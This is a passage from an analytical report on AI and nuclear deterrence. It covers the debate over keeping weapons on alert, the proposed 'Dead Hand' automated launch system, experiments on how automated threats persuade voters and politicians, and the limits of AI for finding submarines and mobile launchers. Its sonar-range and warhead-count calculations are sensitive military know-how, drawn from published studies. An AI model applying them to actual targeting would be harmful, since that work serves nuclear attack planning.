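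On this account, the alert impresses the rival *because* it makes a catastrophe more likely, which is in tension with the claim that readiness is safe. A government can reasonably argue that dispersal protects its missiles at little risk, or that its alert shows resolve by adding risk, but each argument weakens the other.

### The race to restore an alert

American governments have also argued that lowering readiness could encourage an attack. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration considered lowering the alert level of its silo missiles and keeping fewer submarines at sea, but concluded that this might give an adversary a reason to attack before the United States had finished restoring readiness. The Trump administration's 2018 review made a similar argument against taking silo missiles off alert.

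If two rivals have each removed the warheads from their missiles, a crisis could start a race to put them back. If the work takes 24 hours and one side starts six hours before the other, it will have six hours in which its missiles can fire and its rival's cannot. Neither can be certain that the other hasn't already started, so each has a reason to begin at the first sign of trouble, and each will see the other's preparations as a reason to hurry. If both had kept their missiles ready, neither would gain anything by hurrying.

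This example is much weaker if the rival has a few submarines at sea. The state with the six-hour lead could destroy its rival's silos and ports, but the submarines would still retaliate. The race is dangerous mainly for states that have no hidden force or no longer trust theirs to stay hidden, so a belief in AI-enabled detection would strengthen this argument for staying on alert. The drawback is that avoiding the race requires keeping weapons ready even when there is no crisis.

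### A response decided in advance

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made an extreme case for readiness. They worried about response time rather than hidden weapons, and feared that a president could no longer identify an attack, choose a response and transmit the order before it was too late. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can manoeuvre and flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes.

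They considered four options. The United States could build forces better able to survive an attack, including missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first if it had strong intelligence that an attack was coming. It could station weapons close to its adversaries, so that those adversaries had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces to carry one out. They conceded that AI had failed often and that nobody could train such a system on real nuclear wars.

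They objected to relying on surviving forces partly because many Americans would die before the country responded. An automated response wouldn't save those people either, unless the prospect of it deterred the enemy. A country can also retaliate after losing its government. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order the commander to retaliate, but a person still judges whether the attack really happened.

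A rebuttal in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had published the proposal, called such a system "a recipe for disaster". Within two months, Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that most of the interest was critical. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) nevertheless returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

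### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to test whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more convincing. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to respond to any such attack by firing at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin either kept the final decision or gave it to an AI system, which British and American intelligence agencies confirmed Russia had switched on.

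The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, with about 400 reading each version of the nuclear threat. Making the threat explicit raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, from 35% to 56%, and lowered support for crossing it from 54% to 45%. Compared with the version in which Putin kept control, the automated version raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by 13 points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 11% to 20%.

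The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down could have been due to chance.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions of the scenario in random order. The table shows their average answers.

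| MPs' view | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether or not the AI system made the decision. But support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the AI system decided, a difference of ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the machine, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from it.

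These results give the argument from resolve some support, though less among politicians than among voters. The experiments did not test whether dispersal or a shorter launch time would have a similar effect. Respondents also could not choose to raise Britain's own alert level, the response most relevant to the fear of a spiral. In the first experiment, explicit nuclear threats discouraged intervention but increased public support for higher defence spending.

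A real government would have trouble proving that its automated launch system was switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that it would be unlikely to publish the code and might well be bluffing. They advise NATO countries against automating launch and recommend stronger second-strike forces instead, which would give a state less reason to automate.

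### Where the disagreements lie

Those who fear detection, those who trust hiding and those who favour readiness disagree partly about whether the attacker's doubts or the defender's matter more. The attacker has excellent reasons to hesitate, but the defender sets its own alert level and may not count on that hesitation. Calculations can't show whose doubts would matter more to a frightened government, but the history of states that have felt vulnerable might.

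They also disagree about whether a breakthrough would expose a whole force at once, and whether the defender would find out in time to respond. Both questions depend on the physics of the sea and the limits of sensors as well as on AI. A sudden, secret advance would support the pessimists' case, but also strengthen the argument for weapons that can be fired immediately.

When launchers leave their garrisons, supporters of readiness expect a rival to see a determined opponent whose forces are hard to destroy. The rival could instead see preparations for an attack, which would drive a spiral of escalation. Both reactions are plausible, and the same government could react one way in a mild crisis and the other way in a severe one.

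Even if an alert deters an attack, it may add more risk than it removes. If dispersal cuts the chance of a nuclear attack in some crisis from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 200 to the chance of equally destructive unintended use. None of these writers estimates either change in risk.

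## How far AI can help find submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller, and computers to help separate it from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It can find even a nearly silent submarine, but as Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces*, the submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives it a chance to escape.

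### The sonar equation

Engineers estimate whether passive sonar will detect a submarine with this equation:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

Every term is in decibels, a scale on which adding 3 doubles the power of a sound and adding 10 multiplies it by ten. Signal excess is the margin left for detection. By convention, the sonar has a 50% chance of detecting the submarine when signal excess is zero. Machine learning can improve some of the other terms, but not all.

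| Term | What it measures | What machine learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | How loud the submarine is at a distance of one metre | Nothing |
| Transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones | Predict where the loss will be low, but not reduce it |
| Noise level | Background sound at the hydrophones | Filter out some familiar noises, such as a passing ship |
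| Array gain | The benefit of combining many hydrophones to favour sound from one direction | Combine them somewhat better |
| Detection threshold | How far the signal must stand out before the system reports a submarine, at a tolerable rate of false alarms | Recognise fainter patterns without more false alarms |

Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the background noise is 60, the array gain is 25 and the detection threshold is 5. The sound can then lose 80 decibels and still have an even chance of being detected. Sound that spreads equally in all directions loses 20 decibels with every tenfold increase in distance, so it loses 80 decibels over 10 kilometres. If better software lowers the threshold by 3 decibels, the range grows by about 40%, to 14 kilometres. In shallow water, the surface and the seabed can trap the sound so that it spreads only sideways and loses half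 as many decibels. The same 3 decibels would then double the range. Both gains are somewhat smaller where the water absorbs much of the sound.

Sound conditions at sea vary by far more than 3 decibels. Stefanick cites measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan in which small changes in direction changed how much sound was lost in transit by 20 to 30 decibels. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia and Norway, growing ship traffic has recently raised noise by about 10 decibels a decade, which would cancel a 3-decibel improvement in three years. Warming may also help submarines hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound will travel in warmer seas and found that detection ranges shrink in most of the areas it examined.

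Stefanick reports that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. Published networks still perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise, as it is from a distant missile submarine.

### How many sensors an ocean needs

A sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers a circle of 314 square kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Europe, would take about 32,000 sensors, even if the circles could fit together without gaps or overlaps. If submarines became 6 decibels quieter, the range would fall to 5 kilometres and the number of sensors would rise to about 127,000.

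A 3-decibel gain from AI would cut the 32,000 sensors to between 8,000 and 16,000, but the searcher would still have to lay, power and repair thousands of sensors in deep water. American missile submarines can also use tens of millions of square kilometres, more than the 10 million assumed here. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly argued that cheap drones are small, with little power and short-range sensors, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them.

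Large seabed arrays can detect submarines from much farther away. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study's estimates of how well two American systems could hear Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| American system | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
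| Large fixed array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

If every fixed array could detect a slow submarine at 60 kilometres, fewer than 900 would cover 10 million square kilometres. At 5 kilometres, it would again take 127,000. Covering the strait would take two arrays at the longer range and 25 at the shorter, and a navy could afford either. AI therefore makes far more practical difference where submarines must pass through a narrow passage than where they can hide in the open ocean.

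### From a faint sound to a sunk submarine

A sensor network must also keep false alarms manageable. Suppose each of the 32,000 sensors decides once a minute whether a submarine is nearby. Together they make 46 million decisions a day, and if one in a million is a false alarm, operators receive about 46 false reports daily. They can make the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more submarines. Better software eases this trade-off, which may be the most useful thing machine learning can do for submarine hunters.

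The searcher then has to identify what it has found. It may be an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines and carries no nuclear ballistic missiles, or it may be a decoy. According to its Russian designers, the Surrogat underwater drone can travel about 1,400 kilometres while imitating a submarine. Shallow water makes such imitations more convincing at long range because it removes the high frequencies that would help expose them.

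Tracking is even harder. Six hours after the last contact, a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) could be anywhere within 56 kilometres of where it was detected, an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. Tracking software links successive detections into a path, but it can also link false alarms into a path that looks just as real. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become too dense, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power.

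An attack submarine can avoid much of this difficulty by following its target closely. But passive sonar mainly gives the direction of a sound, so the follower must keep changing course to work out the distance. To do that for weeks, it must be faster than its target and quiet enough to go undetected. American attack submarines could once follow Soviet ones this way, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China. Underwater drones usually lack the endurance to follow a submarine for weeks.

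Finally, a weapon has to arrive while the track is still accurate enough to target the submarine. If the nearest armed aircraft is an hour away, a submarine moving at 5 knots can travel 9 kilometres before the aircraft arrives. A disarming strike would also need to succeed against nearly every submarine at about the same time.

Stefanick calculates what a wartime search might achieve in a bastion, meaning home waters that a navy defends with ships, aircraft, mines and sensors. Ten attack submarines looking for five missile submarines would have a 77% chance of finding all five within 180 days, but about a 10% chance within 60 days. If the detection rate grows in proportion to sonar range, as it does in a simple random search, a 3-decibel gain would raise the 60-day chance to between 25% and 48%.

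Even a modest improvement could therefore matter a good deal in a confined sea. But those percentages are the chance that the searcher has found each boat at some point, and it may have lost the first one by the time it finds the fifth. The defender is also searching. If an intruding submarine is three times as likely on any given day to meet one of the defender's sensors as to find a missile submarine, the defender will detect it first three times out of four. The defender can use AI too, and it has better data for training the software because its fixed sensors record the same waters continuously.

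### Five technologies, one useful improvement

The most recent systematic assessment is *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) by Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sanchez found that, of the technologies analysts most often name as threats to missile submarines, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. Sanchez calls the likely advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

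The research used order-of-magnitude analysis, which estimates whether a technology falls short of what it would need by a little or by factors of ten or more. If the gap is large enough, such estimates can settle a question without secret data. Sanchez explained in a seminar outline of the research why the other four technologies fail. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Space-based sensors and lidar, which detects reflected laser light, would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

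Magnetic sensing illustrates the first problem. A submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and Coy (2025) describes in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* how quantum magnetometers can measure this distortion more precisely. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Stefanick gives a typical detection range of about one kilometre and mentions claims of six kilometres for quantum devices. Even at six kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 88,000 sensors. More sensitive instruments would also pick up more decoys.

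Lidar currently reaches depths of up to 200 metres, and some forecasters expect 500, according to *Non-acoustic submarine detection*, a primer from the American think tank CSIS. Satellites can also use radar to look for the faint disturbance a submarine makes at the surface. A submarine can sharply reduce that disturbance by going slower and deeper, and Stefanick found no available evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean for submarines doing both. Pimpale's argument that AI could make radar satellites very cheap therefore leaves out a step, because adding satellites doesn't help if the signal is too weak for any of them to detect.

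Sanchez's finding about AI is less certain than the findings about lidar or satellites. It relies on what algorithms have demonstrated in unclassified research, and navies keep their best recordings and software secret. It is also hard to say much about "coming decades" if AI speeds up research, as in the scenario by Pruet and colleagues in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster. Faster research would not change how magnetic fields weaken with distance, but it could lead to cheaper sensors or reveal a signal that nobody has thought to use.

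### Why a network of drones is hard to run

*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings Institution report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, reaches a conclusion close to Sanchez's. It says that physics "for now" keeps the seas far from transparent, and it focuses on communication. On land and in the air, militaries increasingly connect sensors, computers and weapons in what they call a kill web, so that one machine can find a target and another can attack it. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor argue that underwater physics sharply limits such networks and that stealth will matter more than connectivity.

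AI software finds faint targets best when it can combine the raw recordings from many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present. That requires sending a lot of data between sensors, and underwater drones can send very little. If each drone makes its own decision and transmits only a short report, it discards faint evidence that might have added up to a detection. Transmitting also risks revealing the drone. Seabed arrays cabled to shore largely avoid the problem, but they can't move, and an enemy can cut the cables.

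The United States has also been slow to build the drones. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late. Another American design, the Manta Ray, may take a decade to enter service. Jones says the American effort has repeatedly stopped and restarted. These delays are weak evidence about China's programmes, and engineering problems are easier to overcome than the physical limits on sending data through water.

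### A prediction with a long history

Forecasts of transparent oceans predate the current AI boom. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported a study by Bryan Clark, a former submariner, who argued that low-frequency sonar, flashing lights and greater computing power were making submarines much easier to find. He expected that submarines would need radically new tactics.

The best-known forecast came from the Australian National University, where researchers judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s (Williams 2020, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*). They considered broad areas of science, whereas Sanchez assessed particular devices. The broad approach allows for inventions that nobody can yet describe, which is sensible over 30 years, but it cannot show how any of them would overcome a particular physical limit. Sanchez's approach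 can examine those limits but misses inventions that nobody has thought of yet. The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because a fleet could be safe from every currently foreseeable technology and still be vulnerable in 2055.

Some current writers expect the change much sooner. *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide*, an article from City St George's, University of London, argues that networked machines that run continuously will make even the quietest submarine harder to hide. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says drones able to track American missile submarines are a matter of "when" rather than "if". Its best point is that a submarine would struggle to notice a small, slow drone nearby, since passive sonar may miss it and active sonar would reveal the submarine's position.

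A drone that waited outside a port and followed a submarine to sea would not have to search an ocean. This is a more plausible threat than thousands of sensors, but the drone would need to match the submarine's speed for weeks without running out of power or making much noise. It would also have to start in waters where the defender has most of its patrols and sensors.

### What recent tests and Chinese claims show

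*US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes a July 2026 trial of an AI sonar system during Rim of the Pacific, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating sensors that radio back what they hear, and Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software helped the crews identify targets. When a new sound appeared, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent the helicopter an update. Lockheed says each retraining cycle takes under five minutes. The software let a crew monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

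Retraining a model in minutes could be very useful once a navy knows roughly where to look. But eight sonobuoys, even with a generous range of 10 kilometres each, cover about 2,500 square kilometres, or one four-thousandth of the 10 million in the earlier example. Lockheed gave figures for speed and workload, but not for how much farther away the system can detect a quiet submarine. Someone also has to record and label a submarine's sound before the model can learn it.

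China has made larger claims. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer describe a Chinese plan, called Transparent Ocean, for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian ships near Vladivostok shared tracks and ocean data in real time. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave submarines nowhere to hide. Peck notes that Chinese media have also reported an AI system that combines sonobuoy data with water temperature and saltiness.

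The exercise shows that two navies can exchange data, but finding an American missile submarine that is trying to hide is much harder. The Guardian described the wider run of announcements in September 2025 as mostly Chinese and often speculative. A sensor network in the western Pacific would also threaten American attack submarines more than missile submarines, which have most of two oceans to hide in. By keeping attack submarines away, the network could make China's missile submarines safer.

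Chinese specialists study the American undersea sensor network closely, and Peck (2025), in *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network*, reports that they see a number of weaknesses in it. A network that works well in peacetime may still fail in a war if an enemy can disrupt it.

### Whose submarines are most exposed

American missile submarines are probably the least exposed. They are extremely quiet, and they can reach the open Atlantic and Pacific without passing through a rival's waters. They are most vulnerable on the surface and in port. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, reports that the navy is looking for better ways to protect the boats and their bases from cheap weapons, which are a threat even without advances in sonar.

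British and French submarines are also very quiet. In 2009, a missile submarine from each navy collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that quiet submarines have trouble hearing each other. But Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, and it sails from a single known base, so a searcher can start just outside that base.

Russia's newer Borei-class submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, but its Northern Fleet still had five older Delta IV boats at the time of Stefanick's research. Russia keeps its submarines mainly in Arctic waters and the Sea of Okhotsk, where its own forces can protect them. Finland's entry into NATO has put some of the northern bases within 200 kilometres of alliance territory, which makes it easier to watch submarines leave.

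China's position is harder to judge. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources have claimed the Jin-class is about as quiet as American Los Angeles-class attack submarines, and newer versions have better internal designs. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was partway through a major expansion of its undersea forces. Chinese submarines could hide better in the open Pacific, but they must first pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. If they stay in the South China Sea or the Yellow Sea, they are better protected but have less room to move.

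James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He therefore wanted American submarines to follow each one from the moment it left port. China can take some comfort in the US uncertainty about finding its submarines, but not in the proposal to follow them.

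India has very few missile submarines, and North Korea is only starting to develop such a force, so each would lose most or all of its sea-based deterrent if an adversary detected just a few submarines. Little public evidence shows how quiet their boats are. If AI improves sonar gradually, these small fleets and China's boats in the straits are likely to become easier to detect long before American submarines do.

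### What a worried government could infer

Announcements about Lockheed's SensorMAX or China's Transparent Ocean network are weak evidence that submarines are becoming easy to find. Lockheed would advertise a useful product, and Chinese state media would praise a Chinese network, whether or not that were true. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that a rival can track its fleet, and thinks an announcement is 1.2 times as likely if the rival can as it would be if the rival couldn't. The announcement should raise the government's estimate only to about 6%.

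A navy can learn much more by running the best available software on recordings of its own submarines and measuring the gain in decibels. A gain of 3 decibels would suggest that a rival with similar sensors and software might have achieved something similar. The rival could still have a better secret method, but the navy can use the sonar equation to calculate how much better it would have to be. Covering the 10 million square kilometres with about 320 sensors instead of 32,000 would require each sensor's range to grow from 10 kilometres to 100. That requires a gain of 20 decibels if sound spreads in all directions, or 10 if it spreads only horizontally.

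Software alone could produce such a jump only if today's methods were discarding most of the useful information in the recordings, which Stefanick's account of the limits of signal processing makes unlikely. A sudden, invisible breakthrough against a fleet in the open ocean is therefore less plausible than the claim "AI could find submarines" implies. It is more plausible in a strait or a bastion, where a few decibels can change the odds of detection.

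This assessment should change if a navy repeatedly found a quiet, slow submarine without knowing where to start looking, and published the detection range and false-alarm rate. It would be equally important if a drone secretly followed such a submarine for weeks. Large numbers of new sensors outside a rival's home waters would also be a warning sign, which other states could spot in advance.

A new kind of signal would be more worrying, because making submarines quieter would not hide it. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits one candidate, the nearly undetectable particles that every working reactor emits. An American study during the Cold War reached a rather negative conclusion about the idea, but detectors have improved since.

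Governments can also watch what well-informed navies do with their own submarines. The US Navy's next missile submarine has been its top shipbuilding priority since 2013. This is some evidence that people with access to secret research still expect submarines to stay hidden, but it is not strong, because large programmes can continue long after the reasons for them have weakened. Other governments would have much better reason to worry if the US Navy began to escort its missile submarines on patrol or pulled them back into defended coastal waters.

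## How far AI can help find mobile missiles

Satellites can photograph a mobile missile launcher in the open, unlike a submarine at depth, but a launcher resembles other heavy trucks, spends much of its time under a roof or in a tunnel, and can drive away after someone finds it. To destroy one, an attacker must learn where it is based and how its crew behaves, spot it, tell it from other vehicles and decoys, follow it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves. AI can speed up most of this work, but it can't enable sensors to see through rock or shorten the attacking missile's flight time.

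### Learning where launchers live

Bases are the easiest part of a mobile missile force to find. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018) that commercial satellite images had revealed an undisclosed base with deep tunnels for missiles. Asia Times cites a count of 20 undeclared North Korean bases. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* points out that digging leaves piles of debris, and that a working tunnel needs electricity and a road strong enough for launchers.

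Working out what a building contains is harder. In Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026), analysts discuss new buildings near the South Korean border. The access roads suited military vehicles, which suggested that the buildings would house launchers. One analyst thought artillery rockets were more likely than missiles, but nobody had seen either weapon there.

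The claim that a searcher can track launchers after they leave base is older than modern AI. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argued that American intelligence had been far better at this than outside experts believed. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1985, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such weapons and required it to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of them.

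Much of the effort went into intercepting radio signals. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, and the crews had to talk to each other by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. But if analysts could read the messages and knew from earlier patrols which clearing each code name meant, one routine report would reveal the launcher's exact position.

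The results are still secret. An official history of the US National Security Agency has two pages on the subject, which censors blacked out completely. Long and Green make a good case that the United States tried hard and had some success, but they can't show that it could have found even half of the launchers on a given day.

Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects the big improvement to come from combining many kinds of clue, such as drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informers. AI would direct the search and combine the results. This is a plausible use of AI because no single clue has to be very good. But the method depends on crews keeping their habits, and a unit that always drives to the same clearings in exercises may go somewhere else in a war.

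Crews can also stop transmitting, or switch to landlines or very short radio bursts, and their army can set up hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one. Long and Green argue that a silent unit is badly isolated and would have to wait for late orders unless its commander already had authority to fire. Hiding from interception can therefore push a government toward granting that authority in advance, known as pre-delegation, although Long and Green found no evidence that even Pakistan had done this.

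### What each sensor can see

| Sensor | What it contributes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | Detailed pictures for identifying a vehicle | Night, cloud, netting, tunnels |
| Imaging-radar satellite | Pictures at night and through cloud | Mountains that block its slanting view, decoys, tunnels |
| Moving-target radar | Picks out moving vehicles over a wide area | Launchers that stop or drive very slowly |
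| Drone | Continuous watch over one area | Air defences, tunnels |
| Signals interception | A rough position, or an exact one from a readable message | Landlines, couriers, fake transmissions |
| Hidden ground sensor | Sound, vibration or magnetism of passing vehicles | Someone has to plant it beside the right road |

Optical satellites need daylight and a mostly clear sky. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that land areas meet both conditions about 30% of the time. They checked the weather at four American nuclear bases and found that all four would have been visible at once for only 64 hours in 2021. More satellites don't solve this problem. The American company Planet planned to increase its SkySat satellites' passes over a given place from about six a day to as many as 30, but a cloud that blocks one pass will often block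 the next few.

Weather doesn't block radar, and radar satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large ones would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build, and could image a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground, so matching the 21 would take about 2,100 of them and cost $10 billion to $21 billion, which is still less than the large satellites would have cost. If AI cut hardware costs tenfold, as Pimpale expects, many more governments could afford such a fleet.

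Moving-target radar is harder to use from orbit than from an aircraft, because a satellite moves so fast that a truck's speed barely changes the echo. A Canadian satellite has nevertheless detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour. The US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, have been developing satellites to take over this job from aircraft. How often these satellites would observe a particular road in China is not public.

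Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the best-known estimate of what such sensors could do together. Using maps of North Korea, they calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of its roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight radar drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, could watch about 97% of them continuously. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, points out that this estimate leaves out the work of recognising a launcher in the data.

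Even an AI that recognized every launcher in view would miss those that were hidden or out of view. North Korea probably had no more than 40 launchers for one class of missile, according to The Diplomat's *How Advanced Are North Korea’s Missiles?* (2017), and thousands of tunnels and bunkers to hide them in. If 40 launchers were out on the roads and each had an independent 97% chance of being in view, the chance that all of them were in view at once would be about 30%.

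The drones would also have to survive. The American RQ-170 stealth drone has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, but one crashed in Iran in 2011. Long and Green thought a carefully routed RQ-170 flying from Afghanistan might reach western and even central China, but American forces have since left Afghanistan. Against Russia or China, an attacker would depend much more on satellites.

The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar and optical satellites makes hiding far more complicated, because a crew has to evade both at once. This is true for a launcher under a camouflage net, but a tunnel hides a launcher from both without extra effort.

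### One launcher among a million trucks

Image-recognition software can sort through more pictures in an hour than a room of analysts could in a month, but it also makes more mistakes as it examines more pictures. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software which mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This would mean there are about a million other vehicles for every launcher.

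The problem is much smaller in a country with little traffic. If North Korea had 100,000 trucks and buses on its roads, the same error rate of 0.01% would produce ten false targets alongside 40 launchers, and an attacker could bomb all 50. An error rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false targets.

A second look helps if the software makes its mistakes at random. With an error rate of 0.01% per look, the software would mistake only one vehicle in 100 million for a launcher on two independent looks. But a tanker truck that resembled a launcher on the first pass will probably resemble one on the next, so the second look needs to come from a different kind of sensor.

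Such software can be much less accurate than its reported confidence suggests. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on images of a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, which would have misled a commander relying on it.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since that test, which became public in 2021. Some of Loss's doubts from 2019, such as whether software could work out what a vehicle is for, now look dated. Loss's point about scarce examples has held up better. A searcher has millions of pictures of ordinary trucks but few of a particular launcher, and perhaps none of it in wartime camouflage. Engineers can generate artificial pictures, but these show only the disguises the engineers thought of.

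RAND's "Subversionists" expected the hiding side to trick the software. A change to an image that fools one neural network often fools others, so an army could train its own recogniser, find a paint pattern that defeats it, and expect that pattern to work on some enemy systems. In 2020, researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences against such tricks. But a painted pattern has to work from many angles and may not affect a radar image. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can count on winning this contest.

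Disguising launchers is an older trick that requires no knowledge of AI. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked from the outside exactly like an ordinary long-haul truck. Sharper pictures wouldn't have helped a searcher, who would have had to notice that a truck never delivered anything or always travelled with guards.

### What happens during a missile's flight

A satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. If the next satellite passes over 24 minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 16 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 800 square kilometres. If the attacker fires just before that second pass and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the radius grows to 36 kilometres and the area to about 4,070 square kilometres.

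The next table shows how the result changes with how old the attacker's information is when the warhead lands. It assumes that a large warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. It also ignores gaps and overlaps between explosions, so the numbers for open ground are minimums.

| Attacker's information | Age on arrival | Area | Warheads, open ground | Warheads, one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
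| 24-minute gap, plus 30 minutes for analysts to study the picture | 84 min | 9,850 km² | 126 | 12 |
| 24-minute gap, instant analysis | 54 min | 4,070 km² | 52 | 8 |
| Continuous tracking until the missile is fired | 30 min | 1,260 km² | 16 | 4 |
| Continuous tracking, missile fired from 10 minutes away | 10 min | 140 km² | 2 | 2 |
| New position sent 2 minutes before arrival | 2 min | 6 km² | 1 | 1 |

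AI helps most directly by speeding up analysis, which cuts the number of warheads required per launcher on open ground from 126 to 52. Also closing the gap between satellite passes cuts it to 16, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the attacking missile's flight. Forty launchers on open ground would require 2,080 warheads at 52 each, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed, and would still require 640 at 16 each.

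A mobile launcher's dependence on roads greatly helps the attacker. Many roads and bridges are too weak for an SS-25, which weighs more than 100 tonnes, and rough ground may stop it from leaving the road at all. If it drives for 54 minutes on a single road with no junctions, the attacker has only 72 kilometres to cover, which takes eight warheads. Each junction adds more road, and if the circle contained 300 kilometres of suitable road, the attacker might need 30 warheads. Fetter and Sankaran give similar numbers, with several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road and several dozen for one that can use more roads or leave them.

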